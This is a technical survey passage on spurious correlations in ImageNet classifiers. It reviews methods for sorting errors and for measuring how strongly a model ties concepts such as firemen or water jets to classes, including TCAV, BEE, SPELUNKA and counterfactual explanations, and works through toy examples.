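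A classifier could match wrong test labels if the training labels have the same faults. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) looked up the training pictures most similar to one of a network's "dishwasher" errors. Eight of the ten nearest showed cluttered dishes with no dishwasher in view. If those pictures are labelled "dishwasher", treating dishes as evidence for that label was reasonable given the training data. Faulty labels can therefore create an association as well as make a correct answer look like an error.

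### Context as evidence

People also rely on context. When Vasudevan and colleagues had to decide whether a yellow car was a taxi, they identified the city from a bridge in the background and looked up what taxis there look like. They concluded that the network had correctly labeled the car a taxi.

*How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026) measured how much backgrounds help classifiers. Moving ImageNet objects onto plain or noisy backgrounds lowered accuracy by about 12 to 16 percentage points. When the objects were painted out instead, six representative networks still labeled 13.3% of the pictures correctly on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. So backgrounds contain information about the class, and a classifier that ignored them would do worse on ordinary photographs.

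The same information lowers accuracy when it is misleading. Bersch and colleagues pasted objects into backgrounds from increasingly unrelated classes, and accuracy fell by another 9 to 19 points between the most and least related backgrounds. All 35 models they tested showed the decline. A minority of backgrounds, mostly scenes with human activity or buildings, had the opposite effect.

People are also worse at recognizing objects in unfitting scenes, but less so than networks. *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations* compares people with VGG-16, an old network, on objects in fitting and unfitting scenes, such as a hatchet in a forest or in a supermarket. In the unfitting scenes, accuracy dropped by 13 or 14 points for people, depending on the experiment, and by 27 for the network. *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* (Kul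 and Wills, 2026) used photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings and found that isolating the object improved accuracy for both people and networks.

Using context is sensible when the object is unclear, but harder to defend when the network has already detected the object. Bersch and colleagues checked which class each patch of a picture most strongly indicated inside a vision transformer, a network that divides a picture into patches and combines them to reach a final answer. In some errors, many patches indicated the object's class but the final answer was a different class. Re-ranking the answers using the patches raised accuracy by 5.7 points on the pictures used to develop the method. However, in most of the extra errors on unrelated backgrounds, there was little sign of the object in any patch.

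### Sorting the errors

Vasudevan and colleagues had a panel of five review all 676 apparent errors that ViT-3B, a large vision transformer, made on a 20,000-picture subset. Although this subset already allowed several correct labels per picture, the panel still judged 298 of the errors to be correct or unclear answers, or to have a problematic original label. It attributed 52 of the remaining 378 errors to spurious correlations. In one of these, the network answered "desktop computer" for a picture that showed a mouse, a desk and a monitor but no desktop computer.

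Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, automated this review and applied it to 962 models. Their program tries the following explanations in order and stops at the first that fits:

1. The predicted class overlaps with the label. "Tusker" is an acceptable answer for an African elephant.
2. The predicted class is also in the picture, like the barn beside the ox.
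3. The two classes are easy to confuse, like "cornet" and "French horn". The researchers sorted such classes into 161 groups by hand.
4. The picture shows something that has no ImageNet label, and the network chose a similar class that does. The program looks for training pictures that resemble the test picture and belong to the same group as the prediction. It then checks whether CLIP prefers a name from outside ImageNet's list.
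5. The object is an unusual example of its class, according to the panel's earlier review.
6. The error fits a spurious correlation.

Any remaining error counts as an unexplained model failure. The first two steps remove errors caused by faulty labels, and overlooked objects alone account for up to 60% of a model's original errors.

The sixth step uses a list of classes that tend to appear together. To build it, Peychev and colleagues took 6,622 pictures with more than one label from ReaL, an earlier relabelling, excluding their test pictures, and extracted 13,090 pairs of labels. Dropping pairs that occurred only once, or whose labels belonged to the same group of similar classes, left 1,019 distinct pairs out of almost 500,000 possible ones. An error counts as a spurious correlation if the wrong prediction and one of the picture's true labels form a pair on the list. In their example, the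 picture shows a ski mask and mountains (ImageNet's "alp"), and the network answers "ski" although there are no skis.

A pair needs to appear together only twice to be listed, so "commonly co-occurring" can overstate how often the two are found together. The rule also includes no test of whether the mask or the mountains affected the answer.

### The share of spurious errors

The rule attributes up to 15% of the best models' errors on artifacts (human-made objects) to spurious correlations, making them the second-largest source of error in that group, after confusion between similar classes. The percentage covers only errors that remain after the first two steps, so the share of all the original errors would be lower. The share on artifacts rises as models become more accurate, and it rises faster among the best ones. The share on animals and other organisms is smaller and roughly constant.

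A rising share of spurious errors doesn't have to mean more of them. Suppose a model's total errors fell from 100 to 30 and its spurious errors from five to four. The spurious share would rise from 5% to 13%. A rising share does suggest that as models improve, their other errors fall faster than their spurious ones.

The share for any one model is uncertain, because the program and the panel mostly classify different errors as spurious. The table shows how the program classified the errors that the panel called spurious, for the two models the panel reviewed.

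| Program's explanation | ViT-3B | Greedy Soups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Similar classes | 10 | 7 |
| Similar class for an object without a label | 12 | 5 |
| Spurious correlation | 7 | 8 |
| Unexplained | 23 | 12 |
| Total called spurious by the panel | 52 | 32 |

The program classified 31 of ViT-3B's errors as spurious, but the panel had put 24 of those in other categories. The two methods therefore identified largely different errors as spurious, even though the overall shares were fairly close, at 8% and 14%. Some of the disagreement comes from the order of the program's steps, which gives an error with two possible explanations the milder one. The panel's "spurious" category also included answers that seemed to refer to some object in the picture but didn't resemble the true label. When Peychev and colleagues reviewed all 85 errors that the program had classified differently from the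 panel, they found the panel's category clearly better for only 32.

The 2026 relabelling by Volkov and colleagues could change the share in either direction. It gives multiple labels to 33.3% of the validation pictures, compared with 14.9% in ReaL. With the new labels, more answers would count as correct at the second step, but the list of pairs would probably also grow. Nobody seems to have rerun the sorting with them.

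### Association and resemblance

A wrong answer can come from something that accompanies the predicted class or from something that looks like it. *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (Nguyen, Li and Peng, 2025) gives an example of each. The researchers have CLIP compare a picture with ten short descriptions of each class, such as "four wheels" for "automobile", and check which classes the ten best matches belong to. If the matches come from several classes, the model's answer is less trustworthy.

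In one picture, CLIP classifies a ship as a land vehicle, which Nguyen and colleagues attribute to a road in the scene. A road doesn't look like a car, so this error would come from an association. In the other picture, CLIP classifies a sailboat as an airplane. The boat resembles an airplane from a distance, but the water also looks like sky, so the boat's shape may not be the only cause. Both explanations come from inspecting the pictures and the matching descriptions. Placing the sailboat on a plain background would help separate the two causes. If CLIP still classified it as an airplane, the boat's shape would be enough to cause the error.

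Many resemblance errors fit this view well. ImageNet has no label for chinchillas, so a network that labels one "hamster" has picked a close substitute. The panel put 14% of ViT-3B's remaining errors in this category. However, researchers don't always separate resemblance from association. For example, the SpuriVerse collection of spurious correlations includes a category for "visual resemblance", such as a model mistaking a mannequin for a real person.

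### Errors that better labels do not remove

Some errors remain after careful relabelling. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) includes a picture originally labelled "sunglasses", to which annotators added "T-shirt" and "bubble". Of seven models, three answered "snorkel" and three "scuba diver". The original label was right, and the annotators found neither a snorkel nor a scuba diver in the picture, so all six answers were wrong. Perhaps the bubble suggested water, or the sunglasses looked like a diving mask.

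The deflationary view also does little to explain errors on pictures of graffiti without a train or feeders without a bird, since the induced class is absent and nothing hides the concept. The same is true of the picture of the peafowl among firemen. If the classifier has to choose one of 1,000 labels, guessing from context could be defended for an empty feeder, but "peafowl" was an available and correct label for the picture with the firemen.

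The automated sorting also wouldn't recognise the peafowl error as spurious. The rule requires a pair consisting of the prediction and a true label, here "fire truck" and "peafowl", which presumably never appear together. The firemen connect the picture to fire trucks, but "fireman" is not an ImageNet class, so it can't be part of any pair. The program would probably list the error as unexplained. Graffiti, bird feeders and water jets have no labels in the standard version either, so the 15% figure misses many of the associations that Neuhaus and colleagues found. The program also isn't designed to detect errors caused by a missing concept, such as the cow without its pasture.

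Settling a disputed case requires knowing whether the induced class is visible in the image. If it is, the answer may be correct however the classifier reached it. Existing annotations aren't always enough to determine this. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) traces some apparent spurious correlations in ImageNet to bounding boxes that miss the object or cover only part of it. Others were genuine, and the model focused on a person instead of the object.

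If the induced class is absent, the next step is to remove only the concept and see whether the answer changes. In the "snorkel" picture, this would mean removing the bubble but leaving the sunglasses. A change would show that the bubble contributed to the error, but not why the model connects bubbles with snorkels. Removing the baseball from the whale picture restores the right answer too, yet Carter and colleagues attribute that error to resemblance.

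People's impressions of what caused an error are a poor substitute for comparing pictures with and without the suspected cue. When Yang and colleagues made this comparison for SpuriVerse, it did not confirm more than a third of the errors that human reviewers had accepted as spurious.

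## How to measure how strongly a model ties a concept to a class

An auditor has to examine the trained model if training methods or shared detectors contribute to these errors, because the same counts of concepts in each class's training pictures can then produce quite different associations. If a skewed sample were the only cause, the auditor could find the misleading concepts from those counts alone.

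In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) collected pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption into each one. In one version of the dataset, the caption always named the right class. In the others, a random word such as "rabbit" replaced it in a fixed share of the pictures. They trained a separate network on each of four versions and tested each network on pictures without captions, where one that relied on the captions should do badly.

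Within each version, the captions were equally reliable for cabs and cucumbers. For cabs, all four networks still relied more on the picture than on the caption, even when the caption had never been wrong. For cucumbers, they relied more on the picture as the captions became less reliable. The counts therefore predict the trend for cucumbers but not the difference between the two classes. Perhaps cabs are easier to learn than cucumbers, which would fit the training view, but with only one network per version, the evidence is suggestive at best.

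### Counting concepts in the data

The simplest measure compares how often a concept $c$ appears in pictures of class $k$ with how often it appears elsewhere:

$$D_k(c) = P(c \mid k) - P(c \mid \text{other classes})$$

Automated versions use a model to name the concepts. SpLiCE splits each picture into named concepts and looks for those common in one class and rare in the others. LG has a language model propose concepts from captions, then uses CLIP to score how specific each one is to a class.

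Păduraru and colleagues have two objections to such methods. A concept that appears in only a few pictures can barely change the class average, even if it has a large effect when present. And a concept can be common in a class without the model having learned it, for instance because it is harder to learn than the object. Counts are still useful for choosing which concepts to check, since one can compute them before training anything.

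### Counting concepts among the top-ranked pictures

SPELUNKA, the method of Parent and colleagues, also counts, but it uses the model to choose which pictures to count in. A captioning model describes every picture in a collection, and a language model extracts the objects, descriptions and settings from the captions. The model under study then ranks the pictures by how well they match a query such as "person". The score of a concept is its share among the top $k$ pictures minus its share in the whole collection:

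$$\Delta(c) = p_{\text{top-}k}(c) - p_{\text{all}}(c)$$

To rule out chance, they redraw the collection at random 1,000 times and report a concept only if the 95% interval for its score excludes zero.

For the query "person" on a collection of faces, the model AIMV2 ranked Asian women and smiling people disproportionately high, with scores of +0.19 and +0.12. On a second collection, the scores were +0.17 and +0.06. Across five models, 14 of 15 associations had the same sign in both collections, so most of them seem to come from the models rather than from one set of pictures.

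The captioner makes mistakes, but Parent and colleagues show that these need not reverse the result. Suppose it mentions a concept in a share $\alpha$ of the pictures that contain it and in a share $\beta$ of those that don't. The expected score is then

$$\Delta_{\text{observed}} = (\alpha - \beta)\,\Delta_{\text{true}}$$

A captioner that reports 70% of water jets and wrongly reports one in 5% of the pictures without jets would shrink a true score of 0.80 to 0.52 but leave its sign unchanged. The proof assumes that the error rates are the same for top-ranked pictures as for the rest. This assumption could fail if the captioner has the same associations as the model. For example, a captioner that tends to wrongly report jets beside boats would report extra jets in the pictures that a query for "fireboat" ranks highest.

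A high score also doesn't show that the concept itself moved a picture up the ranking. For example, AIMV2 also favoured people looking directly at the camera, who may smile more often. If they do, smiling would be over-represented even if the model responded only to the direct look.

To test whether their concepts predict the ranking, Parent and colleagues trained a separate classifier to recognise the top 5% of pictures from each picture's similarity to the highest-scoring concepts. With 16 concepts, the area under the curve averaged 0.93, better than four other methods. For jewellery, it was only 0.56 with two concepts, so these results are evidence about the whole set more than about any single concept.

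SPELUNKA is designed for models that match pictures with text. Applying the same idea to an ordinary classifier would mean ranking the pictures by their score for a class.

### TCAV

TCAV ("testing with concept activation vectors"), the method Kim and colleagues introduced, measures what happens to a class's logit when a picture's internal values move slightly in the direction of a concept. Let $h$ be the list of numbers in some layer for a picture $x$, and $v_c$ the concept activation vector, scaled to length one. The sensitivity of class $k$ to the concept is the directional derivative

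$$S_{c,k}(x) = \nabla_h f_k(x) \cdot v_c$$

It is positive if a small step towards the concept raises the logit. The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures for which this happens:

$$\text{TCAV}_{c,k} = \frac{\text{number of pictures of class } k \text{ with } S_{c,k}(x) > 0}{\text{number of pictures of class } k}$$

Any set of pictures, even a random one, produces a vector. To screen out meaningless vectors, Kim and colleagues train the vector many times, typically 500, against different random pictures. They keep the concept only if the average score differs significantly from 0.5, the value expected if the vector is unrelated to the class. This test eliminated vectors that had made "dotted" look important for "zebra". The concepts that passed included red for "fire engine" and women for "apron". As few as 30 example pictures per concept were sometimes enough.

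The score ignores the size of the effect. A concept that raises the logit slightly in every picture scores 1.0, as does one that dominates the decision. In the penultimate layer, the logit is a weighted sum, so the sensitivity is the same for every picture. It equals the weight $\beta_{k,c} = w_k \cdot v_c$, and the score can only be 0 or 1. Scores in between arise in earlier layers, where the effect of a step in the concept's direction depends on the rest of the picture.

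### BEE

Păduraru and colleagues found the link between firemen and "fire truck" with a method called BEE ("Bridging Explainability and Embeddings"), which reads associations from the class weights. It uses CLIP, which turns pictures and phrases into lists of numbers (embeddings) of the same length, so one can compare a class's weights directly with a phrase. The procedure has five steps:

1. Put a linear layer on top of CLIP, and start the weights of each class at the embedding of its name, such as "fire truck".
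2. Train this layer on the labelled pictures while CLIP stays fixed. The weights drift away from the class names, towards whatever helps to predict the labels.
3. Caption the training pictures and extract short phrases from the captions as candidate concepts.
4. Remove words for the classes themselves, so that "pelican" does not count as a spurious feature of "waterbird". For ImageNet, BEE does this with WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy, and 368,170 phrases remain. For smaller datasets a language model helps with the filtering.
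5. Score each remaining phrase for each class, and keep the top of the list. The cut-off is the point where the curve of sorted, smoothed scores lies furthest below a straight line between its ends.

With $w_k^*$ for the trained weights and $M(c)$ for the embedding of the phrase, the score is

$$s_k(c) = w_k^* \cdot M(c) - \min_{j}\, w_j^* \cdot M(c)$$

The second term is the phrase's similarity to the class it fits least. Subtracting it lowers the rank of phrases that fit every class about equally well.

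The top phrases for "fire truck" are "firefighter spraying" (0.34), "group of firefighters" (0.33) and "firefighters" (0.33). The list for "bald eagle" includes both "osprey flying" (0.29) and "row of american flags" (0.27). Ospreys look like eagles, and flags presumably appear with eagles in photographs. The list for "crossword" includes newspaper readers and crochet squares, which resemble the grid. The top phrase for "ballpoint pen" is "wearing a pilot" (0.36), perhaps because Pilot is a brand of pen. The score therefore measures how strong an association is, but not whether it comes from co-occurrence, resemblance or a coincidence of words.

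The score also doesn't separate what the classifier learned from what CLIP already contained. The trained weights are the starting weights plus the drift, so

$$w_k^* \cdot M(c) = w_k^0 \cdot M(c) + (w_k^* - w_k^0) \cdot M(c)$$

Only the second part comes from training on ImageNet. "Firefighter" and "fire truck" are closely related phrases, so the first part is probably large for this pair before training starts. Păduraru and colleagues acknowledge that they can't formally separate the two sources. They think the dataset matters more, because the same concepts also mislead ImageNet networks unrelated to CLIP.

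### The measures on the toy classifier

The toy classifier of fireboats and fountains shows how much these measures can differ. It now has a third class, "koala", with a weight of −0.5 for the water jet and 0 for the hull and the basin. As before, 60% of the fireboat pictures and 20% of the fountain pictures show a jet. None of the 1,000 koala pictures shows one.

The classifier ranks 100 pictures of fountains. Each has a basin with a value of 1, and 20 also have a jet with a value of 3. The over-representation score compares the 20 top-ranked pictures with all 100.

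| Measure for the water jet | Fireboat | Fountain | Koala |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight | 2.0 | 0.8 | −0.5 |
| Co-occurrence | +0.50 | −0.10 | −0.40 |
| Over-representation, ranked by logit | +0.80 | +0.80 | −0.20 |
| Over-representation, ranked by probability | +0.80 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| BEE's score | 2.5 | 1.3 | 0 |
| TCAV score | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

TCAV gives "fireboat" and "fountain" the same score because the jet raises both logits. Ranking pictures by either class's logit also fails to separate the two, since pictures with a jet rise to the top of both lists. Yet the jet makes the model label a fountain "fireboat", because the jet's weight for "fireboat" exceeds its weight for "fountain" by 2.0 − 0.8 = 1.2.

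Ranking pictures by probability distinguishes the two classes, because a class's probability falls when a rival's logit rises more than its own. A fountain picture without a jet gets a probability of 84% for "fountain", while one with a jet gets only 35%. Pictures with jets therefore move to the bottom of the "fountain" list, even though the jet raises the "fountain" logit.

BEE's score depends on which other classes are in the dataset. Without "koala", which has nothing to do with boats or fountains, the scores for "fireboat" and "fountain" would each be 1.3 lower, at 1.2 and 0. For the same reason, scores from a dataset with 1,000 classes can't be compared with scores from a dataset with two. For example, "swimming in the water" scores 0.11 for "waterbird" on Waterbirds, about a third of the score of "firefighters" for "fire truck", but the association isn't necessarily a third as strong.

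The difference between two classes' scores is more informative because the same minimum is subtracted from both, so it cancels. Here, 2.5 − 1.3 gives the original gap of 1.2.

### From a tie to an error

BEE's score can also be written as

$$s_k(c) = \max_{l}\,\big(w_k^* - w_l^*\big)\cdot M(c)$$

The score is therefore the largest push, per unit of the concept, that the concept gives class $k$ over any other class. In the toy example, that other class is "koala". A jet beside a koala pushes the model towards "fireboat" by 2.5 points per unit, more than twice as much as a jet in a fountain does. Likewise, the score of 0.33 for "firefighters" is an upper limit on the push from "peafowl" to "fire truck", and the actual push could be much smaller.

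Even the exact push isn't enough to predict how many errors will follow, because that also depends on what else is in the pictures. If jets never appear with koalas, the strong push causes no errors, while the weaker push on fountains may cause them often.

A medical example from Kim and colleagues shows how a score for one class can mislead. They tested a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. Aneurysms had a fairly high TCAV score for grade 1, although they are a sign of more serious disease, and the network often graded grade 1 eyes with aneurysms as grade 2. After seeing the scores, a doctor wanted to reduce the importance of aneurysms for grade 1. According to the gap formula, that could increase these errors. If aneurysms raise the grade 2 score more than the grade 1 score, lowering their weight for grade 1 alone widens the gap. The correction should instead lower the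 weight for grade 2 or bring the two weights closer together.

TCAV is easy to adapt for this purpose. Instead of the derivative of one logit, one can take the derivative of the difference between two, and compute it on pictures of the true class:

$$S_{c,k}(x) - S_{c,l}(x) = \nabla_h\big(f_k(x) - f_l(x)\big) \cdot v_c$$

For the jet, this value is 1.2 in every fountain picture. Its average size is more informative than the share of positive values, which would again be 1.0. The measure is still valid only if the vector captures the concept and a small step along it predicts what happens when the whole concept appears.

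### Firemen beside a peafowl

Păduraru and colleagues tested three of BEE's associations by adding the concept to pictures of another class. For each prompt, they generated 1,000 pictures with the image generator FLUX.1-dev and checked by hand that the pictures matched the prompt. The classifier was the same linear layer on CLIP that the associations came from.

| True class | Added to the scene | Induced class | Labelled as the true class | Labelled as the induced class |
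| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peafowl | Firemen | Fire truck | 100.0% → 5.3% | 0% → 93.4% |
| Mexican hairless dog | Man in a chair reading a newspaper | Crossword | 47.5% → 0.9% | 0% → 36.6% |
| Bernese mountain dog | Shrimp and pasta | American lobster | 99.8% → 10.6% | 0% → 37.2% |

The peafowl result is very clear. When the model stopped labeling a picture "peafowl", it nearly always switched to "fire truck", and only 1.3% of the pictures got any other label. If the firemen had only distracted from the bird or covered part of it, the wrong labels should have been more varied.

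The results for the dogs are less clear. The Bernese mountain dog lost 89 percentage points, but "American lobster" gained only 37. The other 52 points went to labels that the association between shrimp and lobster doesn't explain. Some of those labels may have been reasonable, since the prompt also put pasta in the picture and ImageNet has a class for "carbonara". The hairless dog was a poor test subject because the classifier recognised it in fewer than half of the plain pictures. The newspaper prompt also moved the dog to a man's lap, where it was probably smaller. A picture of a man in a chair with the dog in his lap and no newspaper would have been a better comparison.

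The rate also seems to depend on where the pictures come from. On 20 ChatGPT-4o pictures of a peafowl and a firefighter, accuracy fell from 100% to 50%. Every error was "fire truck", so the association is not limited to FLUX pictures, though the effect was far smaller than with FLUX. Păduraru and colleagues report the same result for real photographs from a news search. Twenty pictures are too few to measure the rate precisely, but the classifier would probably do better than 5.3% on ordinary photographs of this kind.

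How the cases were selected probably matters too. BEE ranked the phrases by this same classifier's weights, and the three cases were chosen from long lists. They show that a high-scoring phrase can have a very large effect, but finding out how often this happens would require testing a random sample of high-scoring and low-scoring phrases.

### The same pictures and other networks

Păduraru and colleagues also tested many other ImageNet classifiers on the generated pictures. All of them labelled every picture of a lone peafowl correctly.

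| Network | Peafowl with firemen | Bernese mountain dog alone | The dog with shrimp and pasta |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 4.6% | 96.2% | 23.3% |
| ResNet-50, older weights | 30.1% | 73.9% | 54.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | 55.9% | 95.3% | 76.0% |
| ResNet-50, newer weights | 80.1% | 99.7% | 88.4% |
| Swin-B | 81.5% | 95.2% | 72.6% |
| EfficientNetV2-S | 98.3% | 99.2% | 88.1% |

Accuracy on the peafowl ranges from 4.6% to 98.3% across these networks, even though they were all trained on the same ImageNet pictures, so the number of pictures showing firemen with fire trucks is the same for each. That count can suggest that firemen might cause errors, but it is a very poor guide to how much they harm a given model.

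The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same architecture but were trained differently. The list contains 24 architectures with both older and newer weights of this kind, and the newer weights did better on the peafowl with firemen every time, by 12 to 61 points. This comparison tests the data view against the training view, and it favours the training view.

Two other differences complicate the comparison. The newer weights are also more accurate in general, so they may simply recognise the bird more firmly. The newer recipe for ResNet-50 also changes the training images, by blending them together and pasting pieces of one into another, which gives the network some practice with strange combinations.

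The figures for the other networks are accuracies, so they don't show how many of the misclassified peafowl were labelled "fire truck". For the dog, even the accuracy is hard to interpret. RegNetX-3.2GF with its older weights recognised 62.1% of the dogs alone and 69.4% of those with shrimp and pasta, so the generated dogs must differ between the two sets in ways unrelated to seafood.

### Making the weights equal

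A measure that finds the right concepts should also help to correct the model. Păduraru and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss for each concept $c$ on BEE's list:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}(c) = \frac{\tau^2}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\Big[w_k\cdot M(c) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} w_j\cdot M(c)\Big]^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of classes, and CLIP multiplies similarities by $\tau = 100$ to get logits. The penalty is zero when every class has the same weight for the concept. In the toy classifier, it would pull the jet weights of 2.0, 0.8 and −0.5 towards their average of 0.77.

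They tested it on their harsher version of Waterbirds, which omits the rare combinations. Applying the same penalty to other lists of concepts gives a fairly direct comparison between examining the model and examining the data.

| Training on Waterbirds | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No penalty | 43.2% | 72.7% |
| Penalty on random concepts unrelated to the classes | 46.6% | 75.3% |
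| Penalty on LG's concepts, from the data | 50.4% | 76.6% |
| Penalty on BEE's concepts, from the weights | 57.9% | 79.8% |

The list from the weights did best, 7.5 points ahead of the list from the data. On CelebA, the choice of list made little difference. Worst-group accuracy was 9.6% without the penalty, 8.3% with LG's concepts and 10.4% with BEE's. BEE therefore either missed the important concept there or described it in words that don't match what the classifier uses.

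Another comparison shows a smaller advantage for BEE. Păduraru and colleagues added concepts to the text prompts with which CLIP classifies Waterbirds without further training, as in "a photo of a waterbird in the forest". Worst-group accuracy rose from 35.2% to 50.3% with BEE's concepts, 48.1% with SpLiCE's and 46.1% with LG's. When one concept appears in 95% of a class's pictures, counting how often concepts occur with the class finds it almost as well as examining the weights. The advantage of examining the weights should be greater in a dataset like ImageNet, where nobody deliberately added the concept and most candidate concepts are harmless.

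### Starting from errors or from outputs

Another method starts with the model's mistakes. *ESCAPE* (Ahn, Xu and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool in which a person compares pictures the model labelled correctly with ones it labelled incorrectly, notices a recurring concept and marks examples of it. The tool then measures two quantities separately. *Association* is how much more closely the concept matches the training pictures of one class than those of another, based on cosine similarity. *Attribution* is how sensitive the wrong predictions are to the concept, calculated much as in TCAV.

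Separating the two is useful because a concept can be strongly associated with a class without contributing to the errors. However, the association measure adds up the values over all the pictures in each class instead of averaging them, so a class can get a larger total just because it has more pictures.

Any method that starts from errors needs pictures in which the errors occur. ImageNet's validation set presumably has no pictures of peafowl among firemen, so such a method would miss that association, however strong it was. BEE doesn't need such pictures because it uses the model's weights, but it does need access to them.

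*UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) requires neither existing pictures nor the classifier's weights. It starts with a vague prompt, generates a picture from it, and records the probability that the classifier gives the class under study. Two language-model agents use the change in this probability to rewrite the prompt, and the cycle repeats up to 1,000 times. It also tests single words from the best prompts and keeps those whose pictures produce the highest probability.

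This comes close to testing for a harmful spurious feature. In the toy classifier, a jet of 3 on its own gives "fireboat" a probability of 97% and "fountain" 3%. That difference is far clearer than the one TCAV shows. In a real ResNet50, Carnemolla and colleagues found that water, waves and sea animals often triggered "snorkel" when no snorkel was present. In a vision transformer, scenes of someone typing triggered "space bar" whether or not the key was visible.

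The search can only find concepts that can be described in words. It did poorly on "howler monkey", whose pictures contain dense leaves with subtle textures and shapes that are hard to describe in a prompt. It is also slow, taking about four hours per class at 15 seconds per step on two high-end processors, or nearly six months for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. BEE's linear layer trains in about two minutes, after a one-time 12-hour preparation of the captions and phrases.

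## How to tell whether a concept caused a particular error

A classifier can strongly associate firemen with "fire truck" and still mislabel a particular picture for some other reason. If a photograph of a peafowl is labeled "fire truck" and shows one distant fireman and a large red door, the door may have caused the error. The strength of the association isn't enough to tell which one did, because it is a property of the model rather than of the picture.

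Suppose the toy classifier is given a picture of a fountain with a weak jet of 1, a basin of 1 and a sculpture that the network registers as a hull of 1. The jet adds 1.2 to the lead of "fireboat" over "fountain", the hull adds 3.5 and the basin subtracts 3.0, so "fireboat" wins by 1.7. Without the jet, "fireboat" would still win by 0.5, so the error doesn't depend on the jet, even though the jet is tied to "fireboat" as strongly as before. Without the sculpture, "fountain" would win by 1.8.

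### Changing one concept and nothing else

The attribution of an error to a concept is the change in the gap between the induced class $k$ and the true class $l$ when the concept changes and everything else stays the same:

$$A_c(x) = \big[f_k(x) - f_l(x)\big] - \big[f_k(x_{-c}) - f_l(x_{-c})\big]$$

Here $x_{-c}$ is the same picture without the concept. A positive value means the concept pushed the model towards the wrong answer. If the value is larger than the original gap, removing the concept puts the true class back ahead of the induced one. The sculpture passes this test (3.5 against a gap of 1.7) and the jet fails it (1.2). For an error caused by a missing concept, we compare the original picture with one that has the concept added.

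$x_{-c}$ is hard to obtain because nobody has a second photograph that differs only in the firemen. Copy/paste tests and generated pictures show a concept's average effect across many pictures, but explaining a single error requires an altered version of the picture involved. Some methods produce this version with an image generator. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) presents a generator that lets a user switch named concepts on or off while changing the rest of the image as little as possible.

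Even with a perfect generator, several different pictures can count as "the same picture without the concept". *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) uses a classifier that labels faces as young or not. For a description such as "this person, but not young", the framework generates several pictures and calculates the probability that the classifier's output changes. The pictures with grey hair were of poorer quality than the others, which may have affected the result.

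### What a heat map leaves out

A more familiar tool is the heat map, which colours each part of a picture by its influence on the output. It shows where the evidence is but not what it consists of. *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (2023) compared heat maps for two face classifiers, "pointy nose" and "big nose". Both maps highlighted the nose, although the two classifiers tend to respond in opposite ways. Similarly, a bright patch over the firemen would not show whether the network reacted to the uniforms, the helmets or the colour red. A map for a single class can also highlight a jet without showing that the jet supports the other class too.

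Studies disagree on whether heat maps can at least reveal that a model relies on something spurious. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) tested them on models that had learned to link a tag in medical images to a diagnosis, and concluded that they may not reveal a spurious correlation that the user doesn't already know about. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) found that heat maps were very effective and that concept extraction did worst. But it measured whether a trained classifier could tell a spurious model's maps from a normal model's, and in some cases the classifier succeeded with maps in which a person would see no obvious sign of the problem.

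### The smallest correction

Most concept methods avoid generating pictures and edit the network's internal numbers instead. Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2022), in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, look for a small set of concept changes that would have given the right answer. Their method works as follows:

1. Collect 100 pictures with and 100 without each of 170 concepts, such as "snow", "stripes" and "blurriness". Train a linear classifier for each concept on the penultimate layer, and drop any concept it recognises less than 70% of the time. This left 168.
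2. Scale each concept direction $v_i$ so that one unit, $\tilde v_i$, is the largest amount of the concept seen in the pictures used to learn it.
3. Take a misclassified picture $x$ with true class $y$, and search for the amounts $w_i$ to add or remove.

$$\min_{w}\; \mathcal{L}\Big(y,\; t\big(\phi(x) + \textstyle\sum_i w_i \tilde v_i\big)\Big) + \alpha\|w\|_1 + \beta\|w\|_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad w^{\min} \le w \le w^{\max}$$

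Here $t$ is the last step of the network and $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual training loss, which is low when the edited list of numbers gives the right label. The two penalties favour small changes to few concepts. The limits keep the changes realistic by preventing the search from adding snow to a picture that already contains it, removing snow that isn't there, or adding more than the example pictures contained. A large positive $w_i$ means adding the concept would help, and a large negative one means removing it would. The search takes less than 0.3 seconds per picture.

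Abid and colleagues tested the method on models with known faults. They built 20 training sets of cats, dogs, bears, birds and elephants, and in each set one animal appeared only with a particular concept. In one, every dog was in snow. For each model, they took 50 misclassified pictures of that animal without the concept and checked whether the concept was among the three with the highest scores. They also tried a simpler version that adds one concept at a time and ranks the concepts by how much each raises the probability of the right class.

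| Planted association | Full search | One concept at a time | Accuracy with the concept | Accuracy without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dog with snow | 1.00 | 1.00 | 76% | 12% |
| Dog with chair | 0.98 | 0.36 | 74% | 54% |
| Bear with chair | 0.94 | 0.72 | 82% | 44% |
| Dog with sand | 0.76 | 0.90 | 66% | 42% |
| Mean of all 20 | 0.95 | 0.91 | | |

Nearly all of the full search's lead in average score comes from the scenario of dogs with chairs. Without that scenario, both versions average 0.94. Across all 20 scenarios, the simpler version did better in seven, worse in six and equally well in seven. A random choice scored only 0.02. As a control, Abid and colleagues ran the search on a model without planted associations. In 17 of the scenarios it never picked the scenario's concept, but for birds and water it did so in 66% of pictures.

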